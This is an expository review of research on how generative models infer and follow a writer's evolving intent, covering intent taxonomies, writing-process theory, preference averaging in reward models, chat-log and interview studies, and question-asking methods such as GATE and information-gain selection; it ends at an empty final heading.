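# How generative models infer and follow one author's changing intent

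## What an author wants and how much of it a model can know

Generative models produce text, images or code from a request in ordinary language. The request seldom contains everything the author wants, because people leave out what they take for granted and often have not decided the rest. A human collaborator can fill these gaps from shared experience or by asking. A model has less information to work from, and it must repeatedly choose between asking the author a question and producing a draft for the author to react to.

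Suppose an author asks a model for "a personal essay about a hard lesson". The model returns a competent 900-word draft in which the narrator founds a company, loses it, and closes with a paragraph on resilience. The author dislikes the draft but cannot say why. Part of the reason is that she was thinking of the summer her uncle fired her from his restaurant, which she never mentioned. She also has no settled view of how such an essay should end, though she knows she does not want this ending.

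Intent is what the author wants the result to be at a given moment in the work, whether stated or not. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a condition on the outcome, meaning what must be true of the result for the person's wish to be fulfilled. A requirement is one checkable part of an intent. For example, "The narrator works in her uncle's restaurant" is a requirement because anyone can check a draft for it. Other fields use the term more broadly. *Towards Decoding Design Intent* (Luz, Grandi and colleagues, 2026) reviews its use in engineering, software and creativity research and reports interviews with ten creative professionals. Its definition includes the maker's reasons and perspective as well as the result they want.

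### Three kinds of missing detail

The model has to fill in whatever details the author leaves out. Ram and colleagues sort these details by what the author has already decided.

Some details are open, meaning the author has not fixed them and does not mind how they are filled in. Ram and colleagues call such details "underconstrained". For example, the head waiter in the restaurant needs a name, but almost any name will do. A model should pick one and let the author change it, because asking would make the author write a reply and improve nothing. Sonora, a research system for building three-dimensional soundscapes, works this way when a user asks for a sound without giving its volume or position.

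The author has already decided on the restaurant but has not told the model, which makes it an unstated detail ("underexpressed" in the taxonomy). Writing more drafts is a poor way to find it, because the model could invent any number of hard lessons and only one is hers. Asking "Is there a particular event behind this?" would probably reveal it. If the model already has a guess, it can ask the author to confirm it, as DiLogics, a tool for automating work on web pages, does when it is unsure what the user meant. Sometimes an author knows what she wants but can't describe it. Ram and colleagues cite Gensors, a system that lets a parent set up a camera alert for a toddler "getting into mischief". The parent may recognize mischief on sight but be unable to list the criteria, and can supply annotated pictures instead. The essay's author could likewise paste in a page by a writer whose tone she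 wants.

The ending is an unformed ("indeterminate") detail. She has not decided on it, but she will care as soon as she sees alternatives. If the model asks whether the essay should state its lesson, she may well say yes because that sounds reasonable, and then dislike the result. If the model shows her two endings, one that names the lesson and one that stops as she hands back her apron, she may reject the first at once. Until she sees them, she has not formed a requirement that a question could uncover. The training method DiscoverLLM is designed for details of this kind.

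Open and unformed details both arise because a person can commit to an end without settling every part of how to reach it, an idea Ram and colleagues trace to the philosopher Michael Bratman. The two kinds of detail differ in whether the person needs to settle them at all. An unstated detail is already part of the author's intent, but the author hasn't said it.

Systems tend to ask questions when an author has left out a detail and to offer alternatives when she hasn't yet formed a preference, but some do the reverse. VIVID, a tool for turning lecture videos into dialogues, generates four candidates and lets the instructor pick the one closest to a purpose she already had, which helps only if one of the candidates fits that purpose. CASEbot uses open-ended questions to help people turn a vague worry about their health into a plan for an experiment on themselves. How a system should interpret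 an author's reply depends on whether she already had an answer in mind. If she did, a "no" means the model guessed wrong; otherwise it is a new preference that the model should apply to the rest of the work.

The harder problem is telling the three kinds apart. The author's request does not mention the waiter, the restaurant or the ending, so the model has to work out which kind of omission each one is. Ram and colleagues do not offer a test for this. They classified the assumptions about users built into each system's design, because a published description of a system cannot show what its users were thinking. They suggest that future systems estimate how far the user has got and switch between candidates, structured choices and confirmation accordingly. They observe that most existing systems stick to one mechanism.

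### Why intent moves during writing

The idea that writers find out what they want by writing is much older than language models. In *Writing as Problem Solving*, Hayes and Flower (1980) used protocol analysis, in which people think aloud as they work. They reported that writing is goal-directed, that its processes form a hierarchy, and that writers may change their goals as a result of writing. Their process model did not then include these changes in goals, but Flower and Hayes made them central to their 1981 theory. In that theory, writers build a growing network of goals and subgoals as they compose, and what they learn sometimes leads them to change a main goal or set a new one.

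In the essay, this might happen while the author drafts the scene of the firing. She notices that her uncle was more ashamed than she was, and the essay becomes one about him. "A hard lesson" still describes it, but the lesson is no longer hers, and a model that kept using the earlier interpretation would now hinder her. The text already on the page contributes to this change. In *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, Hayes (2012) still considered the importance of the text produced so far one of the useful ideas in the original model of writing, three decades after it appeared. When a language model supplies that text, the author reacts to material she did not plan.

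Research outside writing supports this. Luz and colleagues conclude from the design literature that designers firm up their intent by making things, and that some parts of it stay fixed while others emerge along the way. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Bond and others from 2008 in which people often left out objectives that they later recognised as important, even in strategic decisions for their organisations. This counts against giving the author a long questionnaire at the start, because she cannot yet report some of what she will care about.

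Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, explain why the chat interface makes this worse. The design theorist Donald Norman had described a "gulf of execution" between what a person intends and the actions a machine offers. A chatbot narrows that gulf because the person no longer has to find the right menu or button. But the person still has to form the intention, which earlier design research had mostly taken as given. In the paper's example, a person types "Write a toast for Taylor" but leaves out details that a good result depends on: Taylor is a best friend, the occasion is a retirement, and the toast should last five minutes and include a joke.

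Subramonyam and colleagues divide the gulf of envisioning into three gaps. The capability gap is the difficulty of working out what the task involves in enough detail to hand it over. A person who writes an essay herself makes hundreds of small choices about what to keep and what to leave out, and she may never have put any of them into words. The instruction gap is the difficulty of wording a prompt so that the model does what she means, when small changes in wording can change the output a good deal. The intentionality gap appears when she reads the draft. Because she asked for the essay outright, she skipped the planning she would have done on her own and has no worked-out idea to compare the draft with. She can tell that the draft is wrong but has trouble answering their question, "How can the LLM do better?"

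Their paper is theoretical. It brings together findings from cognitive science and examines three existing interfaces, but it does not measure how often people fall into each gap. One of the older findings it relies on bears directly on what a model should do first. People tend to fixate on an early solution, their own or someone else's, and make local repairs instead of considering alternatives. Subramonyam and colleagues suspect that people with the least developed intentions are the most prone to this. The essay's author might spend an hour improving the paragraph on resilience and never get to the restaurant.

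This complicates the advice to show alternatives when a detail is unformed, because the people who most need to see something are also the most likely to be swayed by a first draft. Ram and colleagues similarly argue that when a system offers candidates, a different set would have produced a different intent. Neither paper establishes how much harm this does. The risk seems to favour showing two or more versions that differ in one important respect over a single polished draft, and asking early about anything the author probably already knows.

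### One author and the average of many raters

A model does not come to the essay without preferences. Developers commonly train it on human judgements: raters compare pairs of responses, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and further training pushes the language model toward responses with a high predicted score. The usual formula for the prediction is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response A to response B is

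P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and r is the score. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the simplest case in which this goes wrong. One user prefers formal text and another prefers casual text. A single score fitted to both comes out about equal for the two styles, and the reward model has nothing useful to offer either user.

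An uneven split is worse for the minority. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) imagines that 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats. The formula then scores directness higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, and training that rewards higher scores pushes the model toward directness for everyone. Gârbacea says such a model serves a hypothetical "average user" who may not exist. The closing paragraph on resilience may be an example. Perhaps most raters like a personal essay to end on an uplifting note and the author does not.

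As a remedy, Gârbacea's position paper proposes that models learn each person's preferences, and it cites gains of 15–30% for personalised models on the LaMP benchmark. Human ratings were less encouraging in a study by Zhang, Liu and August (2026), *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*. The researchers took 550 conversations from 50 real users, had models extract facts and preferences from them, and asked people to rate replies that drew on the results. In 54.6% of cases, the raters found the personalised reply no better than a generic one. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 sort the 1,225 extracted attributes that annotators were unsure about. It classed 53.9% as overgeneralisations, such as the conclusion that someone "is learning French" from one request for a translation. Another 16.1% confused the task with the person, which is a risk for anyone who writes fiction with a model.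 In one case, a model read a fictional cover letter and concluded that the user had spent five years in marketing.

Even an accurate profile of the author would not amount to her intent for this essay. Zhang and colleagues define a user attribute as stable, long-term and independent of context. Her general preference for understated prose is a useful attribute to know, but she may have discovered only twenty minutes ago that this essay has become one about her uncle.

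### How 198 systems treat intent

Ram and colleagues studied how designers have handled this in practice. They searched the ACM Digital Library for papers published from January 2016 to August 2026 in eleven venues run by or affiliated with SIGCHI, the main professional group for research on human–computer interaction, and found 1,352 records. Two of the researchers screened titles and abstracts and agreed to exclude 977. Another 182 were excluded after a full reading, and the team added five papers it knew of, for a corpus of 198. To qualify, a paper had to present a working system or prototype in which AI helps produce something open-ended, such as writing, code or a design.

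They then described each system by six facets of intent, which they had drawn in advance from the philosophy of mind, action and language.

| Facet | What it records | Values | In the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain | How close the intent is to a concrete action | Distal, proximal, motor | "An essay about a hard lesson" is distal; "cut the last paragraph" is proximal |
| Gap | What the design assumes about missing details | Underconstrained, underexpressed, indeterminate, or no gap | The waiter's name; the restaurant; the ending |
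| Commitment | Whether the author is weighing an idea or has settled on it | Desire, intention, or not differentiated | "Maybe it should be funnier" against "keep it under 900 words" |
| Explicitness | Whether the system must infer the wish | Explicit, implicit | A stated instruction against a pasted page with the right tone |
| Provenance | Who determined the intent the system acts on | User-authored, system-authored, co-authored | The restaurant is hers; an ending she picked from two is co-authored |
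| Temporal scope | How long the system keeps acting on it | Momentary, decaying, persistent | Whether "no moral at the end" still holds in the fourth draft |

The strongest pattern, found in most systems, was translation, in which the user describes an outcome and the system turns it into parameters, structure or executable constraints. This assumes that the user already knows what outcome they want and only needs help expressing it. The second pattern was that, for all three kinds of missing detail, systems mostly produce something first and ask people to react. Ram and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that generating candidates now takes few resources. They also think designers overuse this approach, asking users to recognize what they want even when they already know the answer. An author who could have typed "my uncle's restaurant" should not have to look through a set of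 drafts to find it.

Designers had neglected commitment more than any other facet. Almost all the systems acted on whatever the user said, without separating tentative wishes from firm ones. If the author types "maybe it should be funnier" about her second draft, such a system treats the remark as being as firm as her word limit and rewrites the draft as a comedy. Ram and colleagues propose that a system respond to a weakly held idea with a preview or a suggestion, and fully carry out only firm ones. They add that a system's confidence cannot stand in for the author's commitment, because a model can be confident about which idea she is considering before she has decided to use it. They also found that systems seldom present intent as something the user can inspect and act on directly, which some newer writing and design interfaces try to change.

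The reliability of these findings depends on the coding. Two authors independently coded a random 50 papers, discussed their differences, recoded, and resolved the remaining disagreements together. They divided the other 148 between them and met periodically to discuss ambiguous cases, so about three-quarters of the corpus was coded by only one person. Single coding matters most for the gap facet, because deciding whether a design assumes an unstated or an unformed detail takes interpretation. It matters less for commitment, where a few miscoded papers would not overturn a near-total absence. The corpus also consists of research systems from one scholarly community, which may not resemble the commercial chatbots most authors use. The popularity of show-and-react among designers is not evidence that it serves authors better than asking a question.

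### Simulated users and model judges

Many experiments on what serves authors better replace people with language models in one or both of two roles. One is the simulated user, a model that researchers give a hidden goal and instruct to play the person. Simulated users are cheap and can hold thousands of conversations, and because the researchers wrote the goal, they can check exactly how much of it the other model recovered. *SimulatorArena* (2025) argues that simulators built on varied user profiles can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in evaluating assistants. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, are more doubtful. They had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start, showed little real uncertainty,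 and tended to change course instead of objecting when the agent made a mistake. On a 100-point index of resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, against 92.7 for people compared with one another, and the agent succeeded more often with simulators than with people. Some of the models they tested are no longer current, but they found that outside OpenAI's GPT series, greater general ability did not reliably make a model a more realistic user.

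The people in that study were also playing a part, with a written goal, so the comparison does not cover someone who has yet to find out what she wants. A simulated author whose hidden goal includes "do not state the lesson" can give that requirement as soon as a model asks, which the essay's author could not have done. Simulated users are therefore better evidence of how well a model recovers details an author hasn't stated than of how well it helps with details she hasn't worked out, unless their designers build in some way for preferences to emerge.

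A model judge is a language model that scores outputs or conversations in place of a human rater. It is most reliable on checkable requirements, such as whether the narrator works in a restaurant. The evidence that it can judge literary quality is poor. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected ratings of 100 human-written stories and 100 AI-written ones, without telling the human or machine raters which were which. On a five-point scale, people rated the two sets about equally creative, at 3.16 and 3.27. The model judge gave the human stories 4.90 on average and every AI story a 5, so its scores could not help an author choose between two AI drafts. Among the human-written stories, the judge's scores had a rank correlation with people's of only 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

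Personal taste adds another difficulty. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, model judges widely preferred personalised replies that people had found no better than generic ones, and reward models trained on human ratings correlated only modestly with those ratings. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to fit a judge to each person's opinions of short stories, which improved on ordinary fine-tuning across several measures of agreement. The method learns from stories the person has already annotated, and an author who has just rejected her first draft is unlikely to have any available.

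## How writers steer chatbots: evidence from chat logs and interviews

Chat logs avoid the main weakness of simulated users because the people in them had their own reasons for writing. In *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild*, Mysore, Das and colleagues (2025) used two collections of logs to find out what people do after the first draft. One was a random sample of 20.5 million sessions from 2024 with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. The other was WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. They kept English-language sessions with at least two user messages and used GPT-4o to pick out those about writing, counting cover letters and summaries as well as stories. They analysed 250,000 of these sessions from Bing and 68,000 from WildChat.

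### Eleven kinds of follow-up

The researchers clustered similar messages by computer, named the clusters by hand, and repeated this until they found no new kinds. Of the eleven kinds of follow-up they identified, seven are restating the request with a change, elaborating on it, asking a question about the output, asking for more output, changing the style, adding content and removing content. The other four are courtesies, praise, complaints and a label for anything else. GPT-4o then labelled every user message as an original request or one of the eleven. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found 79% of the labels correct for Bing and 85% for WildChat. In most of the errors, GPT-4o confused changing the style with adding or removing content.

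The team turned each session into eleven scores, one for each kind of follow-up. The score for kind f is

(n_f / n) × log(1 / p_f)

where n_f is the number of the user's messages of that kind, n is the number of messages the user sent in the session, and p_f is how common that kind is in the whole collection. The second factor gives rare follow-ups more weight, so that the common ones do not swamp the rest. The researchers then applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between sessions. Seven combinations captured 80–85% of the variance, and the researchers treat each one as a recurring pattern of collaboration.

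This is less of a simplification than it sounds, because if the eleven scores varied equally and independently, any seven of them would capture 64% of the variance. Each pattern accounts for only about 8–15%, and most consist of a single kind of follow-up. People seem to make mostly one kind of follow-up after a draft, but they averaged only two per session, so they had little chance to make more kinds. The similarity between the two collections is better evidence of a general tendency, since the services had different interfaces and users.

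Praise, complaints and courtesies appeared in only 1–5% of sessions. The more common follow-ups, such as restating the request or asking for more, appeared in roughly 18–30%. The essay's author is therefore unlikely to say that she dislikes the model's draft. She is more likely to send a new instruction, and the model has to infer from it what was wrong.

### How the follow-up depends on the kind of writing

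Mysore and colleagues also had GPT-4o label each original request by purpose, such as writing a story or improving a text. They used logistic regression to find which purposes made each kind of follow-up more likely, and focused on links that held in both collections. The researchers could not question the users, so two of them read the 300 highest-scoring conversations for each link and inferred what people were trying to do.

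| What the user does next | Purposes linked to it in both collections | What users seemed to be doing |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for more output | Catchy text such as titles and email subjects; more weakly, scripts and fictional characters | Collecting alternatives, or building a long text in stages |
| Asks a question | Professional documents, summaries, technical texts, fictional characters | Learning a field's facts or norms, or steering a story |
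| Adds content | Professional documents, messages, stories, scripts, characters | Supplying facts or plot that only the user had |
| Changes the style | Improving a text, messages, summaries, online posts | Fitting the text to its readers |
| Restates or elaborates on the request | None | Unclear |

One user sold handmade shoes and wanted an eye-catching subject line for a cold email. The model offered a single line beginning "Fire up your collection". The user asked for ten others without criticising the first or describing the brand. The user probably had no clear wording in mind yet and expected to recognise a good subject line on seeing it. Offering ten subject lines at the start would have helped more than asking a clarifying question.

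Another user asked for a bulleted list of an intern's responsibilities during a neurology rotation, then replied "mention discussions". The user presumably knew what the rotation had involved but hadn't stated this detail, so a question might have uncovered it. Mysore and colleagues found that people who added content overwhelmingly supplied such details. They suggest that models ask for them, or draw on the user's earlier documents, when writing messages and professional texts.

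Restating the request accounted for more of the variance than any other follow-up in both collections, and it is the hardest to interpret. One user asked for a detailed script for an animated video about Pan Am Flight 103, then sent the request again with a line saying the video would be 20 minutes long. The user may have had that length in mind from the start and forgotten to mention it, or may not have thought about length until the first script looked too short. The log would be the same in either case. The researchers found no consistent link between restating and a writing purpose, and they suspect this is because people put so many kinds of feedback into a rewritten prompt.

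The links in the table are also too weak for a model to predict what a particular author will do next. The regressions classified sessions with 61% to 84% accuracy, which Mysore and colleagues compare with 50% for random guessing. But each pattern's group contained only 15–20% of sessions, so unless the researchers balanced the groups first, always guessing "no" would be right at least 80% of the time in most of these tests.

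### What the logs leave out

Mysore and colleagues included only sessions with at least two messages, which excluded people who left after reading one draft. Those people may have been happy with the draft or may have given up. Together with the filters for English and personal computers, this requirement removed more than four-fifths of the Bing sessions. The researchers also ignored the order of follow-ups, so their analysis can't measure how often writers reverse a preference, and they did not trace whether the user or the model first introduced a requirement.

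Writers who give up on AI are easier to find in studies that follow the same people over time. *TombWriter* (2026) describes a study in which Grigis and De Angeli followed professional playwrights for seven months. The playwrights used AI throughout, so a chat log from the second month would have made them look like committed users, but most ended up rejecting it as unsuitable for writing plays.

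Logs can also make a useful exchange look like a failure, because a suggestion the writer rejects may still have helped. Calderwood, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *How Novelists Use Generative Language Models*, observed four published novelists using GPT-2, a far weaker model than today's, in hour-long sessions. One of them compared asking for a suggestion to flipping a coin, which makes you realise how you hope it will land. He was the most likely of the four to reject a suggestion, but also the most positive about the tool's ability to help him find what he wanted to write. The novelists were more willing to follow the model when they had no plan for the piece. This fits Subramonyam and colleagues' suspicion that people with the least developed intentions are the most easily swayed, though four novelists are too few to confirm it.

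Satisfaction is also an imperfect guide. In an experiment reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who relied heavily on a model to write an essay were about as satisfied with the result as people who wrote without one, but they rated it as less creative and less in their own voice. An author may stop correcting a draft because it is good enough, even though it no longer sounds like her.

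### Content-focused and form-focused writers

Interviews can reveal some of the reasons missing from chat logs. In *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025) reviewed 109 papers on AI-assisted writing and interviewed 15 writers, including novelists, academics, a poet and a screenwriter. They asked which parts of the work a writer must control for the text to feel like their own. They used Flower and Hayes's division of writing into planning, translating (turning plans into sentences), reviewing, and monitoring the whole process.

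The writers wanted to keep control of whatever they saw as their main contribution. When the purpose was to convey ideas, as in academic work, they wanted to come up with the ideas, set the goals and control the logical order themselves. After that, they were glad to have a model turn notes into prose or tighten it. When style mattered most, they accepted more help with premises, settings and outlines but wanted to write and revise the sentences themselves. A hobbyist fantasy writer had a model supply an initial setting so they could "jump straight into writing". A literary novelist thought that writers draw on ideas already in circulation and distinguish themselves by their sentences.

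That novelist was also happy to delegate most of the write-up of a research paper, because the conventions of the genre left little room for style. The preference therefore depends on the piece as well as the person. Writers also gave up more control when they were short of time, when the text was unimportant, when they doubted their own skill, and when they trusted the model to do the job well. One writer would hand over almost all of a routine email but would let AI only edit an important project.

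This suggests, roughly, that a model can settle missing details outside the author's main contribution, but should ask about the others or leave them alone. On a research paper, it can choose the phrasing without asking but should not invent a claim to fill a gap in the argument. On a novel, it can propose a setting but should not correct a comma splice, since the novelist sometimes broke grammar rules on purpose. Even where writers wanted help, they insisted on suggestions they could accept, change or refuse. They felt they were losing ownership when a model inserted or overwrote text directly.

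The essay about the restaurant is hard to classify. Reza and colleagues group personal writing with form-focused work, which is a reason to leave the author's sentences alone. But only she can supply the content, her summer in her uncle's restaurant. A model could correct her spelling and suggest an outline without being asked, but it would have to ask her what happened.

Writers have reason to protect their wording. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revised 300 personal narratives. All three models shifted all 13 selected markers of style in the same direction. Telling the models to preserve the author's voice made the changes smaller but mostly didn't alter their direction. So an author who asks for a light edit that keeps her voice may still get a draft closer to the models' shared style.

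Many research systems do not match what the interviewed writers wanted. In the review by Reza and colleagues, a single researcher classed 23 of the 62 systems as "active co-writing", in which the model generates substantial text for direct use in the piece. Half of the systems for creative writing took this approach, although it was the one most likely to threaten the writer's sense of ownership. None of the systems let people switch the AI off during normal use, which some of the interviewed writers wanted to do so that they could concentrate.

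The interviews are limited evidence. All 15 writers were under 35, lived in North American or European cities, and already used AI tools, so the sample excluded anyone who had refused to try them. Many of the quotations about content and form come from one novelist. The writers also described what they would delegate, which may differ from what they actually delegate.

### Playwrights and screenwriters using Fabula

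*Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026), a study with more hands-on writing, supports part of this account and complicates the rest. The team tested a Google DeepMind tool that shows a script alongside a detailed plan of its scenes and beats, the small units of action within a scene. They designed it for both "architects", who plan a story in advance, and "gardeners", who discover it as they write. The study involved 42 experts, mostly playwrights, screenwriters and others in theatre and television. Some gave interviews about the design, and 25 joined three-hour sessions to write with the tool and then discuss it.

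Writers praised the help with structure, and one thought Fabula was much better at setting scenes than at dialogue. This is consistent with form-focused writers accepting help with planning. But many found the plan too rigid. One could not add a character without disturbing the rest of the plot, and another found that every rewrite changed the whole structure. Other edits did not carry far enough. After one writer changed scene 3 so that a character was locked up, the character was still free in scene 6. Writers seldom list everything that should stay the same when they ask for a change, so Mirowski and colleagues added controls for locking parts of the plan and for adding or deleting single elements. Writers in follow-up sessions liked the extra flexibility, though the paper names only two of them.

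Some writers complained that Fabula asked for too much too early. One said that at the start of a story they did not know how many scenes they wanted. Another disliked having to fill in five entries about the audience's response, because this added unwanted structure to the story. Requiring an answer before the writer has settled a detail can be worse than having no answer, since the model will build on a choice the writer never really made. The developers recruited participants through their own networks. They ran Fabula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models may handle some of these requests better, but a better model would not help a writer who has not yet decided how many scenes there will be.

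Writers left other details out on purpose. One gave no indication of the characters' backgrounds, and the model made them white and middle class. Another described a character in gender-neutral terms, and the model produced a white man in his forties. A model that fills every gap with a likely choice will override such decisions, and the author then has to notice the addition and remove it. The model can leave a detail unspecified where the text works without it.

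## Asking questions to learn preferences: the GATE experiments

It is hard to check whether a model's questions have taught it what an author wants, because nobody has a list of right answers for an essay. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) used simpler tasks where they could check this. GPT-4 interviewed a person for up to five minutes, then used the transcript to predict decisions the person made separately. The researchers called this approach generative active task elicitation (GATE), and several later methods for teaching models to ask questions build on it.

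The GATE experiments were designed to address the ambiguity of written instructions. Someone who says they like articles about tennis may follow the professional circuit or may want to improve their serve. A few sample articles might not be enough either, since they wouldn't show whether the person also enjoys satire about tennis.

### Interviews, written prompts and labelled examples

GPT-4 conducted each interview in one of three forms. It asked open questions, such as what hobbies the person enjoys and why; asked yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?"; or invented examples for the person to judge, such as the headline and summary of an imaginary article. In all three forms, GPT-4 took earlier answers into account, and people could explain themselves at any length.

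Other participants used one of the existing alternatives. Some wrote a paragraph describing their preferences, much as a chatbot user writes a prompt. Others labelled real news articles as ones they would or would not read. One group labelled articles picked at random, and another labelled articles taken in turn from 15 clusters of similar articles. The researchers tested labelling only for article recommendations because they had no ready-made pool of examples for the other tasks.

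Li and colleagues describe the goal as minimising

α × (cost to the person) + β × (disagreement between the model's predictions and the person's decisions)

where α and β set how much each part matters. A long questionnaire might reduce the disagreement but would raise the cost. The experiments did not optimise this sum. The researchers capped the time at five minutes and measured prediction and mental effort separately.

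### Results in three domains

The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their planned analyses in advance. They recruited 388 people, with 19 to 31 for each combination of task and method. After the interview, each participant answered yes-or-no test questions, and GPT-4 estimated the probability that the participant would say yes to each one. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the participant said yes and 0.2 if they said no.

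The researchers repeated this with the transcript as it stood after each minute. They plotted how much the score improved, minute by minute, over GPT-4's score with no information about the person, and used the area under the curve as the overall result. A method that learned something useful in the first minute therefore scored higher than one that learned it in the fifth.

| Domain | Participants | What people decided | Interviews against no information | Interviews against the alternatives |
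|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article recommendation | 183 | Whether they would read an article | Significantly better | Significantly better than labelling, especially with open questions |
| Moral reasoning | 121 | Whether stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable in a given situation | Significantly better | Yes-or-no questions scored above written prompts, but the sample was too small to confirm the difference |
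| Email validation | 84 | Whether a string looks like a valid email address | Better, but significantly so only with invented examples | Yes-or-no questions beat written prompts |

Interviews beat written prompts in most comparisons, and yes-or-no questions did so in all three domains. However, the groups were small, and all participants were English speakers from the United States. The gains were also smaller and noisier on a different measure that ignored GPT-4's confidence.

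In email validation, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written prompts than with no information. This may have been chance, but some people described rules they did not follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". People were also overconfident about their prompts. On a seven-point scale, those describing their taste in articles rated how well they had covered the important issues at 5.3 on average, but at 3.9 after seeing the test articles. For moral reasoning, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

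Participants generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt, and often less so, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes or no. They rated the chatbot higher for raising issues they had not considered when the subject was bread theft or email addresses than when it was articles, perhaps because the first two have more awkward borderline cases. A high rating does not show that the new issues changed anyone's decision. Li and colleagues found no sign that interviews shifted preferences, since the share of people who said yes to each test question was similar with and without an interview. But this comparison would miss individual changes that cancelled out.

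### Choosing the question expected to reveal most

The GATE researchers told GPT-4 to ask the most informative question it could. Other methods calculate which question that is by keeping a set of hypotheses about the person, estimating how the person would answer under each one, and choosing the question expected to narrow the set most.

Suppose a model considers four events that might lie behind the request for "a personal essay about a hard lesson": the author lost a job, her business failed, a friendship ended, or she failed an exam. It treats the four as equally likely. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

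H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each hypothesis. Four equally likely events give an entropy of 2 bits. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it.

"Did it happen at work?" divides the events two and two. Either answer leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the question gains 1 bit of information. "Was it a business failing?" has a one-in-four chance of identifying the event. Otherwise it leaves three events, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The average uncertainty left is ¾ × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits, so the gain is only 0.81 bits. The model should ask about work first, and if she says yes, "Were you fired?" will separate the remaining two.

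People's answers are less tidy than this. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use an equivalent form of the calculation that allows for uncertain answers:

gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, given the hypothesis)

If the author is equally likely to answer yes or no to "Do you still think about it often?" whichever event she has in mind, both terms equal 1 bit and her answer gives no information about the event. A method that scored questions only by how unpredictable their answers are would rate this one as highly as the question about work.

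Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, tested the simpler version, without uncertain answers, on 150 shopping tasks. GPT-4 had to work out which of ten similar products a customer wanted, and a second copy of GPT-4 played the customer. Before each turn, the method generated eight yes-or-no questions and chose the one expected to leave the least uncertainty about the product. This method did better with three questions than ordinary prompting did with four.

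Choudhury and colleagues tested their version on Twenty Questions, with one model guessing and another answering. With GPT-4o, it raised the success rate for animals from 45% to 93%, while a method that divided the hypotheses as evenly as possible reached 83%. When the model was asked to pick the most informative of the same candidate questions itself, it succeeded only 70% of the time, so the explicit calculation mattered. The gains were smaller when the method asked 200 simulated users about their taste in films. On that task, a version that ignored uncertain answers did no better than ordinary prompting.

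All these calculations depend on the list of hypotheses. If the author's hard lesson was an injury at work, which isn't on the list, the two questions in the example would still lead the model to conclude that her business had failed. Choudhury and colleagues reduce this risk by generating new hypotheses as the conversation goes on. They also restrict the model to multiple-choice questions, because the possible answers to an open question are too varied for the calculation. In the essay example, this rules out the best question, "What happened?" The answer would provide both bits at once, along with the uncle and the restaurant, which were never on the list. Even a question that narrows the possibilities may do little to improve the essay.

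### Training a model to ask

Calculating the gain of several questions before each turn is slow and takes a lot of compute. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trained a small model to ask better questions without this calculation. It paired everyday requests with invented people, such as Zara, an astrophysicist who lives in the Andes, to make 25,500 combinations. For each combination, GPT-4 used the person's full description to write an ideal personalised answer.

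The model being trained, which had not seen the description, then held ten conversations of up to three turns with another model playing the person. The researchers kept the conversation that made the ideal answer most probable according to the original model, before this fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the model on the questions it had asked in the conversations they kept, then repeated the process.

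Training on questions alone made the model forget how to answer, so it kept asking. Adding the ideal answers to the training data taught the model to state personal details that nobody had told it. The successful version used the model's own answers instead, written after the selected conversations. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to the original's on 72% of tasks. The figure fell to 65% and 62% when other models played the person.

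No real person took part, and GPT-4 both wrote the ideal answers and judged the results. The training therefore rewarded questions that helped a model get closer to GPT-4's idea of what Zara would want. Similar training on essays might teach a model to ask whether the author wants an uplifting ending, if GPT-4 expects someone like her to want one. *TO-GATE* (2025), a successor that penalises ineffective questions, also relies on conversations generated by GPT-4 and acknowledges that real people's preferences could differ.

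More recent training methods reward or imitate information gain directly, but results differ on how far the skill carries over. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to copy a statistical program that updates its estimates after each answer and picks the next question by expected information gain. After ten comparisons between films, the model's recommendation for a simulated user ranked on average in the top 10% of those available, up from about the middle. The skill did not transfer to a type of task left out of training.

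Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*. They rewarded a model for reasoning that led to informative questions in Twenty Questions, and it improved on new categories and on a test of medical interviewing. Training the reasoning may have helped, and so may using ordinary language throughout. However, both Twenty Questions and the medical test had a fixed answer for the model to find.

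### What newer studies have added

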